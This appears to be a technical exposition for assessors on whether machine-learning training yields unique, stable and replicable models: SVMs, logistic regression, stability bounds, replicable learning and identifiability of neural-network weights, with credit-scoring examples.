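A support vector machine classifies an input x by the sign of w·x + b, where w is the vector of weights and b is the offset. Its standard training objective is half the sum of the squared weights plus a penalty of C for each unit by which an example falls short of the required margin. Burges and Crisp (1999) prove in *Uniqueness of the SVM Solution* that only the offset can vary between solutions, and they identify exactly when it does.

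Their example has two points, a positive one at x = 1 and a negative one at x = −1. If C is at least 1/2, the only solution is a weight of w = 1 and an offset of b = 0. For smaller C, the best weight is 2C and the offset can take any value from −1 + 2C to 1 − 2C. With C = 0.1, the weight is 0.2 and the offset can be anywhere from −0.8 to 0.8, so the boundary between the classes can fall anywhere from x = −4 to x = 4. At either extreme, the model misclassifies one of the two training points.

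The tie arises because moving the boundary lowers the penalty on one point by as much as it raises the penalty on the other. Burges and Crisp show that the solution can fail to be unique only when penalties balance in this way, which they expect to be rare. If every example is penalized at the same rate, this balance requires equal numbers of positive and negative support vectors, the examples that determine the weights. Penalizing the square of each shortfall instead makes the offset unique as well, provided the data contain both classes.

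### Logistic regression

Logistic regression turns a weighted sum s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). In training, the loss is log(1 + e^(−s)) for a positive example and log(1 + e^s) for a negative one. The loss keeps falling as s increases for a positive example or decreases for a negative one, but it never reaches zero.

Suppose we fit a single weight w, with no offset, to the same two points. Any positive w classifies both correctly, with an average loss of log(1 + e^(−w)). The loss is 0.313 at w = 1, 0.0067 at w = 5 and 0.000045 at w = 10. It keeps falling as w grows, so no finite weight minimizes it. The same happens with any dataset that a linear rule can separate perfectly, because doubling all the rule's weights lowers the loss on every example.

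*The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) reviews the exact condition for a finite solution to exist. The classes must overlap, meaning that every choice of weights other than all zeros puts at least one example on the right side of the boundary and at least one on the wrong side. If some such choice makes no mistakes, there is no finite solution, even if some examples fall exactly on the boundary.

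They also worked out how often a finite solution fails to exist when the features are normally distributed. If the labels are coin flips, a large dataset almost certainly has a finite solution when there are fewer than half as many features as examples, and almost certainly has none when there are more. If 90 per cent of the labels are positive, the threshold drops to about a quarter. In simulations with 4,000 examples, a solution existed in every trial when the number of features was below 24 per cent of the number of examples, and in none when it was above 28 per cent. Features that predict the label well lower the threshold further, so a lender with highly predictive data is more likely to have no finite solution. A linear program can check any dataset for separation.

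Software returns an answer even when no solution exists, because training has to stop at some point. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that on separable data the weights grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, while their direction converges to the rule with the widest margin. Halving the remaining error in direction requires roughly squaring the number of steps. When the weights grow without limit like this, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the limiting direction as the solution. That direction determines the classifications in the limit but not the probabilities. In the two-point example, the model gives the positive point a probability of 0.993 if training stops at w = 5, and 0.99995 if it stops at w = 10. If a bank set interest rates from these probabilities, the rates would depend on when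 training stopped.

When the classes do overlap, the solution is finite and unique, but gradient descent can still fail to reach it if the step size is too large. Any step size below 2/L converges, where L is the upper bound on the curvature of the logistic objective. The curvature varies and may be well below L at the minimum. A larger step size may therefore work near the minimum, where the limit is 2 divided by the local curvature, but fail elsewhere.

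Meng, Orvieto and Cao (2024), in *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes*, constructed datasets on which training with such a step size can cycle forever among a few weight settings, depending on where it starts. Those datasets relied on extreme outliers, but Meng, Goujaud and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression*, found cycles even when all examples have the same length. In one case with 5,000 weights, the step size was less than half the local limit and the weights repeated every 13 steps. These datasets are artificial, but a guarantee for unseen data has to cover them too. Keeping the step size below 2/L prevents cycles even on them.

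### Procedures that always return the same answer

Some learning algorithms give the same result every time even though they don't solve a problem with a unique solution. Most decision-tree software builds a tree greedily, choosing the best split at each point without looking ahead. If the software also breaks ties by a fixed rule, such as column order, it always returns the same tree for the same data.

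That tree may not be the best one. Suppose 16 records have three yes-or-no columns, A, B and C, and the label is "yes" when exactly one of A and B is "yes". Each combination of A and B occurs four times, and C matches the label in three of the four. Neither A nor B alone helps predict the label, so a greedy algorithm splits on C first. If only two levels of splits are allowed, the greedy tree gets four records wrong, while a tree that splits on A and then B gets none wrong.

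The clustering method k-means has the same weakness. It is meant to find the k centres that minimise the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. The algorithm repeatedly assigns each point to its nearest centre, then moves each centre to the average of its points. Suppose the points are the four corners of a rectangle three units wide and one unit high, and k = 2. Centres at the midpoints of the short sides give a total of 1, the lowest possible. If the algorithm starts from the midpoints of the long sides, it stays there on every run, with a total of 9. If the rectangle is a square, the two arrangements tie, so there is no unique optimum.

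In both cases the answer depends on choices outside the objective, such as the tie-breaking rule or the starting centres. A developer can fix and document those choices, but the result is then a property of the whole procedure and doesn't prove that the objective has one solution.

### One solution that can move a long way

A unique solution can still be sensitive to small changes in the data. Suppose the bank's two columns are nearly rather than exactly identical, with values (1, 1) for one applicant and (1, 1.01) for another. The columns are linearly independent, so least squares has one solution for any pair of target scores.

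| Target scores | Only solution (w₁, w₂) | Score for the input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | (2, 0) | 2 |
| 2 and 2.01 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 2 and 2.02 | (0, 2) | 0 |

Raising one target by half a per cent moves each weight by 1. The scores of the two training applicants hardly change, but the score for an input unlike either of them halves. Statisticians call such a problem ill-conditioned. Its condition number is about 162,000, because the objective hardly changes when one weight rises and the other falls by about the same amount.

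The same flatness slows training. Guaranteeing a millionfold reduction now takes about 2.2 million steps instead of 1,375. After 1,375 steps of size 1/L, the weights would have covered less than 1 per cent of the distance to the solution along the flattest direction. Two runs with different seeds would end with different weights, and a developer could easily conclude that the problem has many solutions when both runs had stopped too early.

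A ridge penalty helps with both problems. With λ = 0.1, the solution for targets of 2 and 2 is (0.971, 0.975), and raising the second target to 2.01 moves it only to (0.973, 0.978).

Everink and colleagues call a problem well-posed if a solution exists, is unique and changes continuously with the targets. For least squares with lasso-type penalties, they prove that if the solution is unique for all targets, it also changes continuously with them. Continuity rules out sudden jumps but still allows large changes. The bank's solution is continuous, for example, yet each of its weights moves a hundred times as far as the target does. The next section covers bounds on that movement.

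A solution is unique only for a fixed set of features. Lipton gives the example of a flu-risk model in which the weight on vaccination could be positive or negative, depending on whether the features include old age, infancy and weakened immunity. Each version of the model could have a unique solution.

### What to verify

An assessor can work through the following checks:

1. Write down the full objective, including every penalty and whether it covers the intercept. Note which settings the developer fixed in advance and which depend on the data.
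2. Check that the objective is convex. If it also has a fixed, positive squared penalty on every weight, it has one solution on any dataset.
3. If it has no such penalty, test the dataset itself for dependent columns, separable classes or free offsets, and repeat the test at every retraining.
4. Compute the condition number and L. Confirm that the step size is below 2/L and that training runs long enough for that condition number. Both figures need recalculating when the data change.
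5. If the weights are not unique, find out whether the solutions give different predictions for inputs that could really occur.

Lipton's claim covers datasets nobody has seen, so only an unqualified "yes" in the middle column below supports it.

| Training problem | One solution on every dataset? | What to check on a given dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | no | whether the columns are independent |
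| Ridge regression, fixed penalty | yes | condition number and step size |
| Lasso | no, though predictions on the training examples are unique | whether the columns that reach the threshold are independent; the range of each weight |
| Elastic net, fixed penalties | yes | condition number |
| Standard support vector machine | weights yes, offset no | whether the offset can move at no cost |
| Logistic regression, no penalty | no, and there may be no finite solution | whether the classes overlap |
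| Logistic regression, fixed squared penalty on every weight | yes | condition number and step size |
| Greedy decision tree | no | tie-breaking rule and column order |
| k-means | no | results from many different starting centres |

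## Checking whether fresh data give the same result

A solution can be unique for one dataset and still change with new data. When a bank retrains its credit model every year on new applicants, the best model will be slightly different each time, even if the applicants come from the same population. An assessor can ask how much the model could change, or look for an algorithm that returns exactly the same model from one year's sample as from the next.

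### How far one example can move the model

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, studied how removing one training example affects what an algorithm learns. An algorithm has uniform stability β if removing any one example from any training set changes the loss on any input by at most β. They wanted such bounds because a stable algorithm's error on its training data is a good guide to its error on new data, but the bounds also apply to retraining.

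Their main theorem covers algorithms that minimise the average loss on n examples plus a quadratic penalty λ‖w‖². The loss must be convex and change by at most σ when the model's score changes by 1, and no input may be longer than κ. Then

β ≤ σ²κ²/(2λn)

To see why, let w minimise the objective F on all n examples, let w′ minimise F′, which leaves one example out, and let D be the distance between w and w′. The penalty makes both objectives curve upward, so F(w′) exceeds F(w) by at least λD², and F′(w) exceeds F′(w′) by at least λD². F and F′ differ only by the missing example's loss, divided by n. Adding the two inequalities therefore gives

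2λD² ≤ (loss of w′ on the missing example − loss of w on it)/n ≤ σκD/n

so D is at most σκ/(2λn). The score of any input then moves by at most κD, and its loss by at most σκD, which is the bound.

Suppose the bank trains a support vector machine with no offset on 10,000 applicants, with λ = 0.1 and input vectors of length at most 1. For this loss σ is 1, so leaving out one applicant changes anyone's score by at most 0.0005. The theorem does not cover machines with an offset, and Bousquet and Elisseeff left open whether it could be extended to them.

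The bound shrinks with more data only if the loss is an average and λ stays fixed. The ridge formula in the previous section adds the penalty to the sum of the squared errors. Dividing that objective by n turns λ into λ/n, and n then cancels out of the bound. An assessor should check whether the software sums or averages the loss.

Retraining on fresh data replaces every applicant, though, and replacing one can move a score by up to 0.001, twice as far as leaving one out. Adding this up over 10,000 applicants gives a limit of 10, which is useless because the penalty already keeps every score between −3.2 and 3.2. In random samples, most of the small changes cancel. McDiarmid's inequality, which Bousquet and Elisseeff used to derive their error bounds, accounts for this and implies that a given applicant's score is within 0.14 of its average over all possible samples at least 95 per cent of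 the time. Two models trained on separate samples will therefore score that applicant within 0.28 of each other at least 90 per cent of the time.

The theorem gives no bound without the penalty. Bousquet and Elisseeff see no hope of getting good bounds from their method for algorithms that only minimise training error, and the bank's two nearly identical columns showed how much such a solution can change. Some algorithms without a convex objective are still stable on average. For k-nearest neighbours, the chance that removing one random example changes a prediction is at most k/n, which is 1 in 2,000 with five neighbours and 10,000 examples.

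A small change in score can also reverse a decision. If the bank approves everyone who scores above zero, an applicant at 0.05 could be approved one year and refused the next. Bousquet and Elisseeff point out that if the loss only records whether an answer is right or wrong, β must be either 0 or 1, and it is 0 only if the algorithm's output doesn't depend on its data. So to study decisions, they had to work with the underlying scores.

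### Requiring the identical model

Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, proposed a much stricter property. An algorithm A is ρ-replicable if, for every distribution of data,

Pr[A(S₁; r) = A(S₂; r)] ≥ 1 − ρ

S₁ and S₂ are independent samples from that distribution, and r stands for the algorithm's random numbers, which both runs share. In practice r is a seed, as *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024) notes, so two teams can share it by publishing one number. The outputs must be identical, and ρ is the chance that they are not. (The 2022 paper called this reproducibility, but its terminology clashed with the usual one, and later papers use "replicability".)

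An algorithm that always returns the same model trivially has this property, so the property is only interesting for algorithms that also learn accurately. Two samples practically never give the same average, let alone the same model. Impagliazzo and colleagues address this by rounding.

Suppose two teams each toss the same coin many times to estimate its probability of heads. One gets 0.512 and the other 0.521. They divide the line from 0 to 1 into cells of width 0.1, and each reports the midpoint of the cell that contains its estimate. The shared seed sets where the cells begin. If the boundaries are at 0.037, 0.137 and so on, both estimates fall between 0.437 and 0.537, and both teams report 0.487. If there is a boundary at 0.515, one team reports 0.465 and the other 0.565. The estimates are 0.009 apart and the boundaries are 0.1 apart, so a random offset puts a boundary between the estimates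 with probability 0.009/0.1, or 0.09. Rounding moves each estimate by at most 0.05.

More tosses bring the two estimates closer together and make a split less likely, but the number needed is large. By a standard bound, about 1,060 tosses are enough to estimate the bias to within 0.05 with 99 per cent confidence. The formula in Impagliazzo and colleagues' proof requires about 193,000 for two teams to also report identical numbers at least 90 per cent of the time.

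### Why the runs must share random numbers

Fixed boundaries at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on would be simpler because they need no seed, and they work for most coins, but they fail when a coin's bias lies on a boundary. For a fair coin, each team's estimate falls just below 0.5 about half the time and just above it the other half, so the two teams disagree in about half of all cases, however often they toss. Moving the boundary to 0.53 would cause the same problem for coins with a bias of 0.53.

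Impagliazzo and colleagues show that no other fixed rule can avoid this. Suppose a rule must decide whether a coin favours heads, and must usually be right when the bias is at least τ away from 1/2. The probability that it answers "heads" changes continuously with the bias, from close to 0 at 1/2 − τ to close to 1 at 1/2 + τ. At some bias in between, the probability is exactly 1/2, so two runs on a coin with that bias disagree half the time.

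A random seed can make the position of the bad bias unpredictable, so that any particular coin is rarely close to it, but it can't remove the bad bias. The same argument gives the minimum number of tosses. With m tosses, the region of frequent disagreement is at least about 1/√m wide, within a range of 2τ, so some coin fails with a probability of at least about 1/(τ√m). A failure rate of ρ therefore requires about 1/(τ²ρ²) tosses, and halving that rate takes four times as many.

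Replicability therefore differs from the uniqueness in Lipton's definition. Ridge regression gives one answer for each dataset regardless of the seed, but that answer changes slightly when the data change. The coin algorithm usually gives the same answer on both samples, but its answer changes with the seed.

When a problem has a unique solution, an algorithm can sometimes be replicable without any rounding. Noivirt, Sorrell and Tsfadia (2026), in *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications*, discuss rules that depend on whether an odd number of certain yes-or-no answers are "yes". If all combinations of answers are equally common, only one such rule fits a moderately large sample, and ordinary equation solving finds it every time. But suppose only one person in m answers "yes" to a particular question, and the sample has m people. About 37 per cent of samples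 will then contain nobody who answered "yes", and the data can't be used to tell whether that question belongs in the rule. If the software's default guess is wrong, two runs disagree nearly half the time. Noivirt and colleagues built the first efficient algorithm that is replicable for such rules on every distribution. It again relies on a random cut-off, this time to decide which patterns are common enough to use.

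### Privacy, and a simple rule nobody can learn replicably

Known limits on replicability come largely from research on privacy. An algorithm is differentially private if changing one person's record hardly changes the probability of any output. This requirement seems different from replicability. It covers changes to a single record in every possible dataset, whereas replicability covers replacing the whole sample with new data from the same distribution.

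Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues (2023), in *Stability is Stable*, proved that replicability and differential privacy are nearly interchangeable. To make a replicable algorithm private, one can run it on many separate batches of data with the same seed and choose an output by a vote among the results, with some added noise. Each person's record is in only one batch, so it can change only one vote. In the other direction, a sufficiently private algorithm has almost the same output probabilities on two fresh samples, so two runs that share random numbers can usually draw the same output. Converting a private algorithm into a replicable one this way requires a finite set of possible outputs and roughly the square of the original number of examples. It can also be very slow. Bun and colleagues describe problems that are easy to solve privately but that no efficient algorithm can solve replicably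 without also breaking public-key cryptography.

This connection rules out replicable learning for some very simple rules, such as a threshold rule, which approves everyone whose score is above some cut-off. If scores can be any real number, no algorithm can learn the cut-off replicably. Ordinary learning is still easy, because any cut-off that separates the approved from the refused in a large sample will do well on new applicants.

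Rounding the cut-off to a grid doesn't solve the problem, because the right spacing depends on the data. If nearly all applicants score between 0.5000 and 0.5001, a grid with spacing 0.1 is far too coarse. The algorithm would have to choose the spacing from its sample, and two samples could lead to different choices. Getting the same spacing from both samples is a smaller problem of the same kind. This regress ends if there are finitely many possible scores, but it may not end if a score can be any real number.

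The Littlestone dimension of a class of rules determines whether the class can be learned replicably. It is defined through a game in which an opponent names an input, the learner predicts its label, and the opponent then announces the true label. The opponent may announce any label as long as some rule in the class fits all the labels announced so far. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes the opponent can force on the best possible learner. For thresholds, the opponent names the middle score, declares the prediction wrong, and repeats this in the half of the range that remains. This forces ten mistakes when there are 1,024 possible scores, but it can continue forever when scores are real numbers, so the dimension is then infinite.

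Earlier research showed that private learning requires a finite Littlestone dimension, and replicable learning requires one too, because of its link to privacy. *The Role of Randomness in Stability* (Hopkins and Moran, 2025) shows that when the dimension is infinite, no replicable algorithm can guarantee better results than random guessing.

Computers store scores with finite precision, so in practice replicable learning is possible but takes more examples. Bun and colleagues showed that a finite class H can be learned replicably from a number of examples that grows as (log |H|)². For thresholds on a 64-bit score, (log |H|)² is about 2,000, before factors for accuracy and failure rate.

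### Agreement without a shared seed

Two teams may be unable to share random numbers, for instance because nobody recorded the seed. Chase, Moran and Yehudayoff (2023) asked in *Replicability and Stability in Learning* how much agreement is still possible. A learner is globally stable with parameter η if, for every distribution that some rule in the class fits, it returns one particular accurate model with probability at least η.

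The fair coin suggests that η can't be much above 1/2, and Hopkins and Moran report that 1/2 is the limit for every non-trivial task. For many classes the limit is far lower. A low limit would not matter much with a shared seed, because Impagliazzo and colleagues can take an algorithm that gives the same result on fresh data more than three quarters of the time and, by using more data, turn it into one that almost always does. Chase and colleagues prove that nothing similar works for global stability. They construct classes of rules for which no learner without a shared seed can achieve an η above 1 per cent.

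Such a learner can still be predictable in a weaker way. The teams with the fixed grid disagree about a fair coin, but they almost always report 0.45 or 0.55. Chase and colleagues call an algorithm list replicable if, for each distribution, its output almost always comes from a fixed list of L accurate models. They prove that the best possible η for a class is exactly 1/L, for the smallest L that any learner can achieve. This smallest L is finite exactly when the class's Littlestone dimension is finite.

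The list is at least as long as the class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Linear rules with an intercept and 99 yes-or-no features have a VC dimension of 100, so for some populations an accurate learner without a shared seed returns its most common model at most 1 per cent of the time. The proof extends the coin argument to many dimensions. As the population gradually changes, the learner's most common model has to change too, and a theorem from topology guarantees a population where many models tie for most common.

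The list must be long when the VC dimension is large, but it can be short even with a large Littlestone dimension. For example, thresholds on 1,024 possible scores have a Littlestone dimension of ten, but a list of two models is enough.

Very little shared randomness solves the problem. Hopkins and Moran show that a task with global stability η needs at most log₂(1/η) + log₂(1/ρ) random bits, rounded up, to reach a failure rate of ρ. If η and ρ are both 1/100, 14 bits are enough, so the seed can be a whole number from 0 to 16,383.

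### How much data exact agreement needs

When some rule in a finite class H labels all the data correctly, which theorists call the realizable case, ordinary learning to an error of ε needs about log |H|/ε examples. Nobody had shown that replicable learning needs more until Larsen, Mathiasen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Replicable Realizable PAC Learning*, found a class that requires about

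(log |H|)^(3/2)/ε

examples, apart from logarithmic factors. If log |H| is 100, exact agreement raises the requirement by a factor of about ten.

Their class works like a panel of d dials, each with k positions. A dial's setting determines which half of its positions get the label 1. Each example consists of a randomly chosen dial, a position on it and that position's label. The learner must work out all d settings.

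In the proof, Larsen and colleagues fix the seed and consider the model that the algorithm returns most often for each true setting of the panel. If two settings differ by at most one step on each dial, a small sample is often not enough to distinguish them, so the algorithm's most common output is usually the same for both. The proof treats the settings as points in a network, with each one connected to its neighbours, and shows that any group of settings connected mostly to each other must be very large. Many settings must therefore share the same most common output. But an accurate model can be close to only a limited number of settings, so a sample that is too small leads to a contradiction.

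They also give a replicable algorithm that needs only about this much data on the same problem. It uses the shared seed to put all the rules in a random order, estimates the dials from the sample, and returns the first rule in that order that is close enough to the estimate. Two runs with similar estimates usually return the same rule.

Larsen and colleagues don't know whether other classes are harder, or whether the true exponent is 3/2 or 2. When no rule fits the data perfectly, the exponent is known to be 2. Their theorem assumes at least 10¹¹ dials, so it describes how the amount of data needed grows but can't be used to calculate how many applicants a bank needs.

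### Settling for less than an identical model

Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye (2026), in *Approximate Replicability in Learning*, propose three weaker properties. Each makes it possible to learn any class with a finite VC dimension, including thresholds on real numbers.

Pointwise replicability requires that, for any input chosen in advance, the two runs give the same label with probability above 1 − ρ. The two models may still disagree on some inputs. This guarantee could suit an applicant who only cares about one decision.

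The method first trains many ordinary models on separate samples and finds the share of them that would approve each applicant. The seed sets a random cut-off for each applicant, anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent, and the method approves the applicant if the share reaches it. Suppose an applicant's share is 70 per cent in one run and 72 per cent in another with the same seed. The two runs disagree only if the cut-off falls between 70 and 72, which has a probability of 2 per cent. A simple majority vote would fail for applicants whose share is close to 50 per cent, just as the fixed grid fails for a fair coin.

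Because the cut-off is random, an applicant whom 70 per cent of the models would approve still has a 30 per cent chance of refusal, depending only on the seed. Both runs usually make the same decision, but that decision would be hard to justify to the applicant. The algorithm also needs a separate step to learn the labels of very common inputs directly. Without it, one unlucky draw could misclassify half of a population made up of two equally common kinds of applicant.

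Approximate replicability compares whole models. With probability above 1 − ρ, the two models must give the same label to all but a small share γ of the population. Thresholds are learnable under this requirement because two slightly different cut-offs give nearly everyone the same label. Hopkins and colleagues note that for some tasks, such as estimating an average, approximate agreement follows almost automatically from accuracy. Two estimates within 0.01 of the true average are within 0.02 of each other.

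Semi-replicability again requires identical models, but both runs also receive the same pool of unlabelled examples. For thresholds, this pool provides the missing grid, since the algorithm can choose among cut-offs between the shared scores.

In the table, d is the VC dimension and α is how much worse the model may be than the best rule. The last column assumes d = 100 and α = ρ = γ = 0.1. It leaves out constants and logarithms, so it is only useful for comparing the rows.

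| Property | What must match | Number of examples | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (ordinary learning) | nothing | d/α² | 10,000 |
| pointwise | the label of any one input | d/(ρ²α²) + 1/(ρ²α⁴) | 2 million |
| approximate, with γ = ρ | labels on all but a share ρ of inputs | d/(ρ²α²) + 1/ρ⁵ + 1/(ρ²α⁴) + 1/(ρ⁴α²) | 3.1 million |
| semi-replicable | the whole model | d²/(ρ²α²) labelled, d/α shared without labels | 100 million labelled, 1,000 shared |

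None of these properties removes the need for shared randomness. Hopkins and colleagues prove that when the VC dimension is 2 or more, no accurate algorithm without shared randomness can guarantee, for every distribution, a 99 per cent chance that two models will agree on at least half of the population.

### Checking a supplier's claim

A supplier who claims replicability should be able to name the step that produces it, such as random-offset rounding or a shared random order. The supplier should also commit to the seed before seeing the data. In the coin example, anyone who picks the offset afterwards can report any number within 0.05 of the estimate.

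An assessor with plenty of data can test the claim by drawing a new seed and two fresh samples, running the algorithm on both samples with that seed, and repeating this many times. If 300 pairs all match, the failure rate is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Impagliazzo and colleagues count this testability as an advantage over differential privacy, which is very hard to verify by testing. But the test covers only the population that supplied the samples, so a claim about every distribution needs a proof.

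Even a proof assumes that both samples come from the same distribution. If the bank starts advertising to younger customers, or a faulty form corrupts some of the records, the theorem no longer applies to a comparison of the old and new models. Lipton's phrase about unseen datasets isn't limited to data from the same distribution.

None of these guarantees cover standard neural network training. Its objective is not convex, so Bousquet and Elisseeff's penalty theorem does not apply, and it has no step that rounds two similar networks to the same one. Using the same seed for two training runs does not help, because a shared seed makes an algorithm replicable only if the algorithm is designed to use it for that purpose. The rate at which such networks disagree therefore has to be measured.

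A developer could still apply the pointwise method to neural networks, since it works with any learner. With 100 networks per run, each trained on its own sample, an input that splits the networks evenly would get different labels in about 6 per cent of pairs of runs, compared with 50 per cent for two single networks. The developer would have to train 100 networks for every update, which is feasible for a small credit model but not for a large language model.

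## Checking whether a neural network's function fixes its weights

A neural network never has a strictly unique best setting of its weights, because simple symmetries, such as swapping two hidden units, change the weights without changing the function. If the weights of two networks with the same function could differ only by these symmetries, an assessor could ignore the difference. Whether they can differ in other ways depends on the type of unit, the network's shape and sometimes the particular weights.

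### Reordering and rescaling

Many networks use rectified linear units, or ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Two such units are enough to compute the absolute value of a number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

If a network has two hidden units with incoming weights of 1 and −1, and both outgoing weights are 1, swapping the units changes the incoming weights to −1 and 1 but does not change the function. A layer of 512 units has 512! orderings, or about 10^1166, all of which give the same function.

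This swap shows that the training objective isn't convex. Both orderings fit data from |x| perfectly, so if the objective were convex, their average would too. But the average's incoming weights are both 0, and it outputs zero for every x.

ReLU units can also be rescaled without changing the network's function. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias (the constant it adds to its weighted inputs) by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, and dividing its outgoing weights by that number cancels the effect. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) notes that reordering units preserves the function in many architectures, whereas positive rescaling is more specific to ReLU and similar activation functions.

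The squared penalty that gives ridge regression a unique solution removes only the ambiguity caused by rescaling. Suppose a unit has one incoming weight of 4 and one outgoing weight of 1, so their squares add up to 17. Rescaling both to 2 lowers the total to 8, the smallest possible, so the penalty selects that version. But reordering the units doesn't change the total, so all 512! orderings have the same penalty.

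Units that use the S-shaped function tanh have a different symmetry. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the sign of all of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. In a layer of 512 tanh units, this multiplies the number of equivalent weight settings by 2^512, or about 10^154.

*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) reviews the cases where mathematicians have proved that the known symmetries are the only ones in networks without unused or duplicate units.

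| Type of unit | Known symmetries | Are these the only ones? |
|---|---|---|
| tanh | order, sign | yes |
| a family of sigmoidal functions | order | yes |
| z^m, with m large compared with the layer widths | order, any nonzero rescaling | yes |
| linear, with hidden layers of equal width | any invertible matrix | yes |
| ReLU | order, positive rescaling | not always |
| attention heads | order of heads, any invertible matrix on each head's output | proved for a single-head model with linear attention; open for deep non-linear ones |

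Attention heads are the parts of a language model that combine information from different positions in a text. The results for them cover simplified models without skip connections. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, are standard in real language models, so no theorem in the table applies to a current chatbot.

### Reading weights off the creases

The theory began with tanh networks in 1992, when Héctor Sussmann gave conditions under which the function of a network with no superfluous units determines its weights, up to the known symmetries. In 1994 Charles Fefferman showed that, under certain conditions, the function of a deep tanh network determines both its architecture and its weights, again up to symmetries.

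For ReLU networks, researchers use the sharp corner in the function where a unit switches on. Suppose a network with inputs x and y has a hidden unit that computes ReLU(x + 2y − 3), with an outgoing weight of 4. The unit is off on one side of the line x + 2y = 3 and on on the other side, so the network's function has a crease along that line. The position of the crease gives the incoming weights up to a common factor. The slope changes by (4, 8) across the crease, which is the product of the incoming weights (1, 2) and the outgoing weight 4. A unit that computes ReLU(2x + 4y − 6) with an outgoing weight of 2 would make the same crease, so the common factor remains unknown because of this rescaling symmetry.

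The crease also doesn't show which side the unit is on. ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) have the same crease, and they differ only by a term without any crease:

ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z

Usually the rest of the function settles the matter, because reversing a unit would leave an extra sloping term that nothing else cancels. But several reversed units can cancel one another's terms. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives an example with two inputs, three hidden units and one output:

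f(x, y) = ReLU(x + y − 2) + ReLU(−x − 1) + ReLU(−y − 1) − 6

g(x, y) = ReLU(−x − y + 2) + ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(y + 1) − 10

Reversing the three units subtracts x + y − 2, −x − 1 and −y − 1 from the output. These terms add up to −4, and the change in the final constant cancels their effect, so f and g are the same function. At the origin, both functions equal −6, but the three units all output 0 in the first network and output 2, 1 and 1 in the second. No reordering or positive rescaling turns one network into the other, so an explanation of which units respond to an input in one network would not apply to the other.

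Ramakrishnan proves that for networks with one hidden layer, all symmetries come from this identity except immediate ones, such as those of order, scale and duplicate units. The weight settings with no symmetries beyond order and scale are dense, meaning that there is one arbitrarily close to any setting. In the example, changing one outgoing weight from 1 to 1.1 destroys the cancellation. The extra symmetry requires weights to satisfy exact equations, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost never have it.

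### Deeper networks

In a network with two hidden layers, a second-layer unit's crease bends wherever it crosses a first-layer unit's crease, because the second-layer unit's inputs change slope there. The bends show which unit comes first, and their size reveals the weight connecting them.

*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) uses this idea in an algorithm that needs only the network's outputs. The algorithm searches along straight lines through the input space for points where the slope changes, which lie on creases in the function. At each point, it fits a flat surface to the crease and tests whether the crease stays on that surface far away. Creases that never bend belong to the first layer. The algorithm recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks. A company that keeps its weights secret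 but answers unlimited queries may therefore be revealing some of those weights.

Their proof requires the creases of connected units to cross and every crease to be visible in the output. It also excludes a zero-volume set of networks, which matters because Ramakrishnan's two networks meet the geometric conditions.

For each ReLU architecture whose layers never get wider from input to output, Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, constructed a network whose function determines its weights, except for the order and scale of its hidden units. Reordering and rescaling hidden units are therefore the only weight transformations that preserve the function of every network with that architecture, though particular networks may have others.

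Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, point out that these two results rule out different alternative weight settings. Rolnick and Körding show that no other network satisfying the same geometric conditions computes the same function. Phuong and Lampert rule out all alternatives except possibly a set with zero volume. Neither result excludes every other weight setting, so an assessor who reads that a network's weights are "unique" should ask which alternatives the proof covers.

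Grillo and Montúfar prove that every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has an open set of identifiable weights. Weights are identifiable if any other weights in the same architecture that compute the same function are a reordering and rescaling of the originals. A set is open if any small enough change to one of its members gives another member.

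In this construction, the creases from each layer run almost parallel through a chosen region of the input space, and every crease from the next layer crosses them all. At every point of the region, at least one unit in each later layer is on, though not always the same one, so the earlier creases remain visible in the output. The function therefore determines the weights uniquely among generic weights. The functions that non-generic weights can compute form a set of lower dimension, so some of the constructed networks compute functions that no non-generic weights can.

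### Counting the dimensions of the function space

The theorem also gives a network's functional dimension, which is the number of independent ways its function can vary. For these architectures, it equals the number of weights, including biases, minus the number of hidden units. A network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has 2 × 3 incoming weights, three hidden biases, three outgoing weights and an output bias, for a total of 13. Each hidden unit's scale is arbitrary, which removes one dimension per unit, so the functional dimension is 13 − 3 = 10. Reordering the hidden units doesn't reduce it further, because a swap jumps between separate weight settings instead of changing the weights gradually.

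In larger networks, the functional dimension is only slightly smaller than the number of weights. A network with 784 inputs, 512 hidden units and ten outputs has 407,050 weights and a functional dimension of 406,538, so almost all independent ways of changing the weights also change the function the network computes.

These figures are maximums. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) shows that redundancy varies across the weight space. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two units each, and one output has 15 weights, counting biases, and a functional dimension of at most 11. If a unit in the second hidden layer has two negative incoming weights and a negative bias, it never switches on, because its inputs come from ReLU units and are never negative. Its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight can then all change slightly without affecting the function,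 leaving at most eight independent ways for the function to vary.

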